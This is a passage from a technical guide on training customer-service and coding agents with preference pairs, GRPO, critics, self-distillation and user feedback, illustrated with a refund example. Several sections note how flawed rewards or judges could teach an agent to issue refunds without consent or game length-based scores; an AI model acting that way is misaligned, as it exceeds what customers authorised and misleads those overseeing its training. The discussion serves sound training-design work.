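The simplest method is to run a task several times and pair a success with a failure. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) used a similar method, ETO, to train agents in simulated online shopping, science experiments and household tasks. ETO starts with a model that has already learned to imitate expert attempts. The model tries each training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the two attempts form a pair, and the one with the higher reward is preferred. After training on these pairs, the model tries the tasks again to produce new pairs.

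These are the average rewards, out of 100, for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The science and household tests used task variations that were not in the training data:

| Training | Shopping | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Also imitating its own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Also learning from pairs (ETO) | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

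Including the failures clearly helped in a way that adding more successes did not. But scores rose for only two rounds in shopping and science and one in household tasks, then fell. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because every round reused the same tasks and expert attempts.

They also tried pairs made only from the model's own attempts, without any expert. An untrained model scored 17.9 on shopping, and training it on these pairs lowered the score to 12.5. When the model was first trained to imitate its own successes, it scored 48.4, and training on pairs then raised the score to 51.2. A builder should therefore use imitation until the agent succeeds fairly often, then train on pairs.

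### The DPO loss

ETO trains on its pairs with DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for people's choices between two responses. The usual approach had been to train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs. In an automatically scored environment, the verifier makes the choice instead of a person. For each pair, DPO minimizes

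L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The context, such as the conversation and tool results so far |
| y⁺, y⁻ | The preferred and the rejected response |
| π(y\|x) | The probability that the model in training gives to a response |
| π_ref(y\|x) | The same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model |
| β | A setting that controls how far the model moves from that copy |
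| σ | A function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The difference between the logarithms is now log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss drops to 0.22, so further training on this pair can reduce the loss only a little. With β = 0.1, σ gives only 0.53 and the loss is still 0.63, so most of the loss remains to be reduced. A small β therefore lets the model move further from where it started.

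DPO also gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. Builders should therefore track the probability of the preferred responses during training, as well as the loss.

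### How many attempts produce a pair

A task produces a pair only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one usable pair is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

The subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. With p = 0.3 and K = 4, the result is 1 − 0.008 − 0.240, or about 75%.

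| Success rate | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 34% |
| 30% or 70% | 42% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

For a fixed total number of attempts, more attempts per task don't necessarily give more pairs. At a 30% success rate, 400 attempts give about 75 tasks with a pair when spread over 100 tasks, and about 84, with more varied pairs, when spread over 200. Repeating tasks many times makes sense mainly when tasks are scarce.

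A group of eight attempts with two successes and six failures contains 12 possible pairs. Because these pairs reuse the same attempts, they are much less useful than 12 pairs from different tasks. Limiting the number of pairs per task stops a few tasks from dominating the training data.

### Good steps in failed attempts

A whole-attempt pair marks every step in the failed attempt as worse, including the correct ones. Suppose one agent handles order 481 correctly, while another refunds the jacket without asking as soon as it sees that size M is out of stock. Both began by looking up the order and the stock. If their wording was identical, these steps cancel out in the DPO loss. But if the second agent checked the stock first, or greeted the customer differently, training makes those harmless choices less likely too. In a longer attempt, one mistake can make more good steps less likely.

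Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first step. They tried a finer version that replayed the expert's attempt up to some point, let the agent choose the next action and labeled that action by the final reward. With the settings that had worked for whole attempts, the shopping score fell to 8.3. More cautious settings gave 62.8, slightly below the score before any training on pairs. The researchers suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of a single action's quality, so the labels may not have shown which action was better.

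### Pairing single decisions

Yuan and colleagues obtained such labels by saving the environment at each decision and trying alternatives from exactly the same state. They did this after fine-tuning their model, Davinci-Tool, on demonstrations:

1. The agent attempts a task, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. Before each of the agent's turns, the software saves the state, the conversation and the list of available tools. It keeps up to 10 of these points.
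3. At each point, the agent's original decision becomes one candidate, and the same model samples two alternatives at random.
4. The software restores the saved state for each alternative. The agent carries out the alternative, then finishes the attempt, again choosing the most likely tokens.
5. The verifier scores every finished attempt. If one candidate led to success and another to failure, their two turns form a pair. Each point contributes at most one.

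DPO then trains only on the turns that differ. What happens after each turn determines which one is better, but the loss doesn't include it. On average, the shared conversation was about 3,340 tokens long and each competing turn about 70.

A task can require up to 21 completed attempts: the original plus two alternatives at each of 10 points. The alternatives start partway through, so they cost less than full attempts. The method produced 1,150 pairs, compared with the 30,395 demonstrations in the earlier stage. Yuan and colleagues tested the model on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks, on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and on MCP-Atlas:

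| Test | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| – retail | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| – telecom | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| BFCL multi-turn, average | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| – missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| – missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

SFT produced about nine-tenths of the total improvement on all three benchmarks. DPO's gains of 2.2 to 3.4 points are still good for 1,150 pairs, if they can be reproduced. Some of the gains come from very few tasks, about seven of 114 for retail and about three of 89 for MCP-Atlas, so another run could give different results.

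The clearest gain was on tasks where the user leaves out a necessary piece of information. The score fell slightly on tasks where a necessary tool is missing. That drop may be chance, but pairs that reward finishing the task could also make an agent more likely to act when it should say that it can't. A builder can guard against this by including refusal tasks among those that produce pairs. Training a second model to imitate only the preferred turns would show whether the rejected ones contribute anything.

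### One pair from order 481

The most useful point to save in the order 481 task comes just after the stock lookup returns zero for size M. The customer has asked for a medium and hasn't mentioned a refund. The agent could now offer a refund to the gift card, refund the jacket without asking, or offer a refund to the credit card. Under the five conditions for order 481, only the first choice leads to a reward of 1. A training pair made from the first two choices would contain:

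| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context (x) | The service rules, the tools, the conversation, the order record and the stock count of zero |
| Preferred turn (y⁺) | "Size M is out of stock. I can refund $80 for the jacket to your gift card. Would you like that?" |
| Rejected turn (y⁻) | A call to refund_items for the jacket and the gift card |
| Stored for checking only | The saved state, both endings, the final tables and the result of each condition |

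The user brief must stay out of the context, because the agent won't have it when it talks to real customers. But the saved point needs to include the brief and any record of the simulated customer's mood or progress. Otherwise, the customer in one branch might behave as if the conversation had just begun.

This pair exists only because the verifier checks consent. Comparing databases would give both turns a reward of 1 and produce no pair. It could even produce the opposite pair if the simulated customer left before accepting the polite offer, because that attempt would score 0. DPO would then teach the agent to refund without asking.

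### When chance decides the label

Davinci-Tool's agent always continues with its most likely tokens, so its later turns add no randomness of their own, but a simulated customer whose replies vary still does. Suppose one way of explaining the refund leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the builder tries each once. The better explanation succeeds and the worse one fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons. The worse one succeeds and the better one fails in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In the remaining 48%, the results are equal and produce no pair. The worse explanation is therefore marked as preferred in 16/52, or 31%, of the pairs.

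The problem is small when the decision largely determines the outcome. If one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, only about 1% of pairs are reversed. The problem is worst when the decision doesn't matter. If simulator errors spoil 12% of conversations, as in τ²-bench's retail tasks, two equally good turns will still produce a pair with a meaningless label in 21% of comparisons.

One remedy is to finish the conversation several times after each choice and compare the number of successes. Another is to require a margin, so that a narrow lead doesn't count. For choices that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the effects are:

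| Continuations per choice | Lead required | Comparisons that give a pair | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 success | 52% | 31% |
| 3 | 1 success | 72% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 success | 80% | 21% |
| 5 | 3 successes | 18% | 7% |
| 8 | 4 successes | 17% | 3% |

Repetition alone helps little. Requiring a margin accounts for most of the improvement, but with five continuations and a lead of three, each pair takes about 56 conversations, compared with about four when the builder tries each choice once. A sensible compromise is to try each choice once, then repeat only the comparisons that gave different results.

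Having the customer reply by a fixed rule takes less compute. For order 481, a small program could accept any refund of the jacket alone and turn down everything else, whatever the agent's wording. Both choices would then face the same customer. But the better choice might be better only for that customer, so it makes sense to test both choices on the same set of several fixed customers.

Random errors weaken the preference a model learns but don't reverse it on average. In the 60/40 example, correct pairs still outnumber reversed ones by more than two to one, so with many pairs from similar situations, a model trained with DPO would learn a mild preference for the better explanation. Errors are less likely to average out in a small dataset. Davinci-Tool's 1,150 pairs came from 1,049 different contexts, so few situations appeared more than once.

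Tree search repeats attempts as part of collecting pairs. *Agent Q* (2024) describes a search that repeatedly follows a path through the agent's possible actions, completes the attempt and passes the result back to every action on the path. It divides its visits between promising actions and those it has tried less often. These results gradually give each action an estimated value, and two alternatives at the same point can become a DPO pair if their values differ enough. The search tests more combinations than Davinci-Tool's method, which branches only from the original attempt, but it has to restore earlier states many more times. According to Yuan and colleagues, Agent Q also relies partly on the model's evaluation of its own intermediate steps.

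### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

Some tasks have no exact final state, such as helping someone write a blog post. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, form pairs for these tasks by simulating what would happen after each possible reply. At every turn, a model writes several replies. For each one, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns, three times over. The reply's score is the average of

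task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

The task score compares the result with a reference, such as a finished article or a set of unit tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one, a lower-scoring reply becomes the rejected one, and the conversation continues from the preferred reply.

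Scoring replies by simulating how the conversation continues changes which ones are preferred. In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but adds steps the user didn't want, without mentioning them, while another asks about the details first. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A score based on the current result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Only the score based on the simulated conversation strongly favored the question.

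Wu and colleagues used this method to train Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task. DPO with new pairs collected during training raised its pass rate on programming tasks from 9.3% to 13.0% and its accuracy on mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions gave 11.0% on programming and 12.5% on mathematics. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. The study is better evidence than simulated scores alone, because its participants had no part in creating the pairs.

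The labels are still noisy. For programming, preferred replies scored 0.49 on average and rejected ones 0.21, but the standard deviations were 0.62 and 0.76. Much of this spread probably comes from differences between tasks, so it doesn't mean that most pairs are wrong. But each reply was scored on only three simulated futures, so some must have been preferred by chance.

The model also learned to ask too much. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but its accuracy on clear questions fell from 90% to 72%. In the user study, some people complained about having to repeat information they had already given.

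A two-turn limit could end the simulation for order 481 before the refund. A builder with a database check should let every conversation run to its end. They should also leave out the judged engagement score unless reading the conversations shows that it tracks something useful.

### A critic that knows the answer

Simulating several futures for every reply takes many conversations. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second model, the critic, to score individual turns. In the paper's main test, an agent can question a simulated colleague about a Python function for up to 10 rounds before writing it. Hidden unit tests then score the code. The critic is trained on pairs of complete attempts, one better than the other. It scores every turn and learns to give the better attempt a higher total. Over thousands of attempts, it can learn which kinds of turn tend to appear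 in successful ones.

The critic also sees the reference solution, which the agent never does. It can therefore recognize when a question about an edge case uncovers a necessary detail, even though the question may look like a waste of time to someone who doesn't know the answer. For order 481, the critic could see the user brief and the required final state.

Once the critic is ready, the agent writes 16 candidate responses for each stored turn. The critic ranks them, and DPO uses a random candidate from the top half as the preferred response and one from the bottom half as the rejected response. This stage needs no new replies from the simulated user.

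| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Functions that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the hidden information, the critic's pairs were worse than pairs of whole attempts. The method also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training samples it did worse than whole-attempt DPO, and it overtook DPO only as the number grew. When Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing a turn's score by its length, the agent wrote shorter and shorter responses until its success rate fell to 3.6%.

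A critic that is given the answer could also reward lucky guesses. If its input shows that the customer will accept a refund, it might favor an agent that offers one before checking the stock. The verifier would catch this in a full attempt, but the critic scores turns without running the conversation to its end. A useful check is to finish the conversation from a sample of the preferred turns and see whether the agent succeeds.

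A general language model can also choose between single steps without extra training. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) executes several candidate tool calls, shows the results to a model and pairs the call the model chooses with each of the others. The agent's accuracy rose from 53.85% to 60.26% on GTA and from 16.97% to 20.61% on GAIA, two tests of tool use with images and files. This approach is useful when nobody can write a verifier, but each label is only the model's judgment of one step. A judge that sees "refund successful" after one candidate and only a question to the customer after another could easily choose the unauthorized refund. In SWEET-RL's tests, an untrained judge often judged responses by length and format instead of usefulness.

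### Using the scores directly

Reinforcement learning with GRPO doesn't need pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an extra model to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the average of a group of attempts at the same task instead. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives each attempt's advantage as

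A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the agent's tokens from the two successes more likely and those from the six failures less likely, while limiting the size of each update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more responses per prompt than other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

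GRPO has the same difficulty with good steps in failed attempts, since every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A larger group reduces the problem. If all eight attempts begin with the same stock lookup, the two positive and six negative advantages roughly cancel, and training barely changes that step. Rare successes get more weight. A single success in eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, so a false positive there is especially harmful.

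Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested whether more detailed scores help. They built eight environments with simulated users, including guessing games, travel planning and an adaptation of τ-bench, and trained on five of them. Many of these environments give partial rewards during the conversation, for instance when the agent discovers one of the user's preferences. The researchers varied how they scored the whole attempt and how they divided the credit among its turns. "Discounted" means that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. The scores are averages over all eight environments:

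| Credit for each turn | Score for the attempt | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Rescaled turn reward | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Discounted later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

Using each turn's raw reward as its credit made training collapse, because most turns earn no reward. A clarifying question may score zero and still make later success possible. Equal credit worked best for both models, which suggests that simple rules for dividing credit can do more harm than good. The models also stopped improving early and at a lower level when they weren't first fine-tuned on demonstrations.

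The advantage of discounting is less certain for customer service. On the τ-bench tasks, the larger model did better with the plain sum (0.212 vs. 0.182), while the smaller one did better with discounting (0.200 vs. 0.133). The only reward for order 481 comes at the end, so discounting would just favor shorter conversations. If each extra turn reduced the reward by 10%, the reward would be 0.66 for a success after five turns and 0.48 after eight. This could give an agent a reason to skip a useful explanation, but not the request for consent, as long as the verifier checks for it.

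### Pairs or direct scores

The same group of attempts can supply either method. Le, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolBrain*, describe software in which a builder switches between DPO and GRPO by changing one setting. The results above come from different models and tasks, so they can't show which method gives the most improvement for a fixed budget. The practical requirements are a better guide:

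| What the builder has | Method to try after SFT |
|---|---|
| Scored attempts in storage, with no way to restore their states | DPO on whole attempts |
| Thousands of stored attempts with reference solutions | A critic that sees the solutions, then DPO on turns |
| Restorable states, and failures that depend on one or two decisions | DPO on single decisions |
| A reliable verifier and an environment that can run thousands of copies | GRPO |
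| An open-ended task with no exact final state | Pairs from simulated future conversations |

DPO is easier to stop and inspect because a builder can read a sample of pairs before training and remove those with doubtful labels. With GRPO, new attempts go straight into the next update, so a fault in the verifier can shape the agent before anyone notices. But DPO's stored pairs become outdated as the agent changes. Once the agent no longer issues refunds without asking, it learns little from more pairs about that mistake, whereas GRPO keeps collecting the current agent's mistakes.

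For the shop, a sensible start is pairs at the points where the service rules apply: before a refund, a choice of payment method or a refusal. If the agent then fails mostly in ways that no single decision explains, such as losing track of a long conversation, GRPO on complete attempts is the better next step.

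## Turning outcomes into corrections

Preference pairs and GRPO use the fact that one attempt did better than another, but neither includes a description of the mistake. The reward is 0 whether the agent refunds order 481 to the wrong card, also refunds the belt, or never asks for consent. A correction adds the missing information, and can be a repaired response, a written note about what to do differently, or a separate weight for each token of the original response.

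### What a pass or fail leaves out

Suppose the agent offers to refund $80 to the customer's credit card instead of the gift card, and the customer agrees. Four places hold information about why this attempt fails:

| Source | What it might contain | Available after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed conditions | The gift card holds $0 and should hold $80 | No |
| Tool replies, or test errors for code | $80 refunded to the credit card | Yes |
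| The customer's next message | "Fine, go ahead" | Yes |
| The simulator's private reasoning | "I paid with a gift card, so why the other card?" | No |

The customer's message looks like approval, although the customer noticed something odd. Real users do this too. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues point out that a user who recognizes an incomplete response may rephrase the request instead of mentioning the problem.

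The last column determines what the agent has to learn. The agent can learn to react to error messages because it will also get them in real work. But it won't get a list of failed conditions when it serves real customers, so it has to learn to avoid the mistake without one.

Corrections are most useful on tasks that the agent almost never solves. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, the agent learns nothing from the scores, but each attempt still has its own list of failed conditions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent learning from rewards alone needs on the order of 1/p attempts to find a reliable direction for improvement, where p is the success rate, or about 100 attempts at a 1% success rate.

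### Retrying with the feedback in view

The simplest correction is a second attempt that the verifier accepts:

1. The agent attempts the task and fails.
2. The software restores the state from just before the mistake and adds feedback to the agent's context, such as "You offered the credit card. The rules allow refunds only to the original payment method."
3. The agent writes a new turn and finishes the task.
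4. The verifier scores the new attempt, and the builder discards it if it fails.
5. The agent trains on the repaired turn in its original context, with the feedback removed.

Without the reset in step 2, the retry would start after the jacket had already been refunded, and the refund tool would return an error. Removing the feedback in step 5 is just as important, because otherwise the agent might learn to offer the gift card only when someone reminds it. The repaired turn also must not refer to the feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues tell the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or its earlier attempt.

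Earlier methods used retries differently. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) had an agent write a short reflection on its failure and keep it in the prompt for the next attempt. The model didn't change, so it kept nothing from the failure once the reflection was gone. SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own first answer without outside feedback. The model still needs a second attempt to benefit, which helps little if the first has already sent money to the wrong card.

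*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning on successful responses written with the help of feedback, as a baseline for the paper's own method. This fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 131 programming contest problems from 27.9% to 42.7%, slightly above GRPO's 41.2%. The model's average score on four unrelated tests fell slightly, from 43.5 to 41.4.

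Keeping only the successful retries wastes the others. Song, Chen and colleagues use both by giving each retry the advantage

A = R(retry) − average R(first attempts).

If a quarter of first attempts succeed, a successful retry gets an advantage of +0.75 and a failed one gets −0.25. If good feedback makes 95% of retries succeed, all eight retries in a group will succeed 66% of the time. Comparing them with their own average would then make every advantage zero, even though the agent's first attempts were still poor. Comparing retries with first attempts avoids this.

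They also tried a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique of its own response alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures below are success rates on first attempts without feedback, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts, with a critique between them | Learning from retries | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
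| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (grids) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Simply including critiques during training improved first attempts on only one of these four tests. The two methods designed to help models apply what the critiques teach to their first attempts did much better on the puzzles, but only slightly better in mathematics.

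A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, so part of the gain may come from a much stronger model teaching a weaker one. Replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct gave worse results. This shows that the critiques' content mattered but leaves open whether a weaker critic could supply it. In the shop, the verifier's conditions can provide much of this content without a stronger model.

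### Self-distillation: the model re-reads its own response

A retry requires the model to generate a second response. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the model re-reads the first response with the feedback in view. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the task x. As the teacher, it also sees the feedback f. Both calculate probabilities for each next token of the response y that the student has already written, and training moves the student towards the teacher by minimizing

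L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎)).

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. Each update changes only the student, because updating the teacher too could reduce the difference by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

For any possible next token v, the loss works like an advantage of

A(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎)].

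A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n and got the feedback "Don't include n." When the model re-read its code with this feedback, the probabilities changed mainly where the range had to end earlier. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same advantage.

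SDPO can also raise the probability of words that the agent never wrote. If the agent offers a refund "to your credit card", feedback about the payment rule should make the teacher assign a higher probability to "gift" than to "credit" at that point. Training then makes the agent more likely to write "gift", without needing an attempt that contains it.

On the programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with GRPO's 41.2%, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. Both methods used a random half of the scoring tests during training, so the result is better evidence of fast learning on those problems than of skill on new ones. SDPO can also make progress before the first success. On nine problems that the untrained model almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts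 without training.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared different kinds of feedback in a shorter training run:

| What the teacher sees, besides the problem | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original attempt hurt because the teacher then tended to repeat it. For the shop, this suggests giving the teacher the failed conditions and a successful attempt from the same group, if there is one.

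The evidence for service agents is weaker. On new science questions and tool-use tasks, where the teacher saw only successful attempts and no written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. But on the tool-use tasks alone, SDPO scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO with one model and 2.9 points lower with the other. In those tasks, the model has to make the right tool call for a single request, and the researchers leave longer agent tasks to future work.

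SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It gained more over GRPO with larger models and did worse than GRPO with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher should also change slowly. When it was always identical to the latest student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Keeping the teacher close to its starting point gave 50.6%. Before training, one can test the model by giving it feedback on 100 failed attempts and counting how many it can repair. If it repairs few, its re-reading is unlikely to guide training well.

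### Coaching notes from the simulated user

*MIMESIS* extends self-distillation to conversations with users by using the simulator's private thoughts. After the conversation, a coaching model reads the public conversation H, one of the agent's responses y, and the simulator's thought and next message. It then writes a short note h about how the agent could have done better.

A copy of the agent scores the response again with the note in view. For each token yₖ, the method calculates the difference

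Δₖ = log π(yₖ | H, h, y₍<k₎) − log π(yₖ | H, y₍<k₎)

and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1:

gₖ = σ(βΔₖ).

The coaching loss is

L_coach = −average of gₖ log π(yₖ | H, y₍<k₎),

and the full training loss is L_GRPO + αL_coach. The settings in *MIMESIS* are β = 5 and α = 0.01. The update treats the weights as fixed numbers, so the agent can't reduce the loss by changing its opinion of the note.

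Because σ is never negative, the coaching loss never directly lowers a token's probability. If the note makes a token less likely, the token's weight falls towards zero and it gets almost no support. The lack of a direct penalty limits the harm a bad note can do to a good token. The task reward, through GRPO, still penalizes failed attempts.

Here is an invented example for order 481:

| Part | Text |
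|---|---|
| Agent's response | "Size M is out of stock. I can refund $80 to your credit card. Shall I go ahead?" |
| Simulator's private thought | "I paid with a gift card. Odd that they want to use the other card, but I just want this done." |
| Customer's next message | "Fine, go ahead." |
| Coaching note | "The order was paid with a gift card, so offer to refund the gift card. Keep asking for agreement before you refund." |

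The weight depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the note makes a token r times as likely, the weight is rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). With invented probabilities and β = 5, the results could be:

| Token | Probability without the note | With the note | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stock" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "refund" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| "credit" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| "Shall" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

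The note gives the strongest support to "Shall", which begins the request for consent, and almost none to "credit". GRPO alone would penalize both equally. With α = 0.01, however, the coaching offsets little of this penalty. In a GRPO group with two successes and six failures, each failure has an advantage of −0.58, while coaching adds at most 0.01 per token if both losses average over tokens in the same way.

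Tokens with low weights can still become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible tokens at each point must add up to 1. Suppose the agent writes "credit" in 60% of its attempts and "gift" in 40%, with average weights of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. If training fitted the weighted examples perfectly, the new probabilities would be proportional to 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.9, or 14% and 86%. The coaching loss can make "gift" more likely in this way only if some attempts contain it. If the agent always writes "credit", SDPO or a verified retry could still introduce a better word.

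*MIMESIS* reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent trained in five environments. The researchers tested it in those five and three others, with nine simulated users that were not used in its training. Coaching raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09. The average rose with each of the nine users, by 0.21 to 2.57 points.

The improvement didn't extend to customer service. In the environment adapted from τ-bench, coaching lowered the score with five of the nine users and raised it with four, and the average fell from about 15.6 to 14.3. That difference is only about two tasks out of 165, so it may be chance. In travel planning, the score rose with all nine users, from an average of 13.8 to 17.4. The results may differ because travel planning depends more on unstated preferences, which a private thought can reveal, while refunds depend more on exact rules and tool calls. The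 overall gain of 1.56 points is therefore not good evidence that coaching would help a shop agent handle refunds.

### Feedback from real users

Companies with deployed agents also have reactions from real users. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team collected 125,528 recorded sessions in which the company's senior software engineers worked with a coding assistant. A language model labeled 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's full response. It judged each response mainly by the user's reaction.

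After the opening rounds, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users usually moved on to their next request when the work was right and commented when it was wrong. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues found a similar imbalance in public chatbot conversations, where a model classified 14.15% of user reactions as critical and 1.26% as praise. A builder who counted only praised work as successful would have few positive examples, and treating neutral reactions as failures would mislabel most of the good work.

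The labels separate what the user felt from whether the complaint was fair. This matters for service agents because a customer who insists on a refund to a different card may get angry when the agent correctly refuses. The labeling model also has to quote the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the signal is unclear.

The Qwen team first tried giving tokens different weights in supervised fine-tuning: 1.2 for positive spans, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. A span is a continuous stretch of the assistant's work with the same label. The results depended heavily on the negative weight:

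| Weight for negative spans | Average score on three coding tests |
|---|---|
| 0 (discard them) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding the negative spans made the model worse, probably because work that displeased a user still contains many correct steps. Lowering their weights can't teach the model to avoid mistakes either, since any positive weight still trains it to imitate the span, only less strongly.

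The team's main method, Span-KTO, can move the model away from bad spans. It builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. For each span S, it calculates how much more likely the span has become since training began:

r(S) = Σ log [π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)],

where the sum covers the tokens in the span and π_ref has the same meaning as in DPO. It compares this with z, a running average over spans:

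- positive span: loss = −λ₊ σ(β(r(S) − z))
- negative span: loss = −λ₋ σ(β(z − r(S)))

The first loss falls when a positive span becomes more likely than the average, and the second falls when a negative span becomes less likely. The two λ's set how strongly positive and negative spans count. The model simply imitates neutral spans.

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a 54.2% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, while Span-KTO achieved 59.8% using the same sessions. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering test, the rates were 14.8% and 28.1%. Adjusting the weights alone gained only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. These figures compare each method's best saved version, so they may slightly overstate the performance of all of them. The gain on Aone-bench may be especially large partly because the test closely resembles the work of the company's own engineers.

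The results support using negative reactions as well as positive ones. They don't show that simulated reactions would work equally well, because these engineers were responding to code they needed for their jobs. The method also requires an agent that is already good enough for people to use every day.

### When a correction teaches the wrong thing

MIMESIS learned from thoughts that people had reported, but the thoughts it produces in a new conversation are still a model's guesses. The simulators of Naous, Boutilier and colleagues learned instead from thoughts and ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from chat logs. The simulators' ratings are not a record of what any user felt, but they worked as rewards about as well as those of an external judge model and cut the computation needed for training by more than half.

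A simulated user's invented thoughts can lead to harmful advice. In one retail conversation in *MIMESIS*, the customer is a private person reluctant to share information. The real participant in this role questioned the request for a name and ZIP code, then supplied them. The larger MIMESIS simulator kept refusing and asked for a transfer. A coach that trusted the simulator's thoughts could advise the agent to stop verifying customers' identities.

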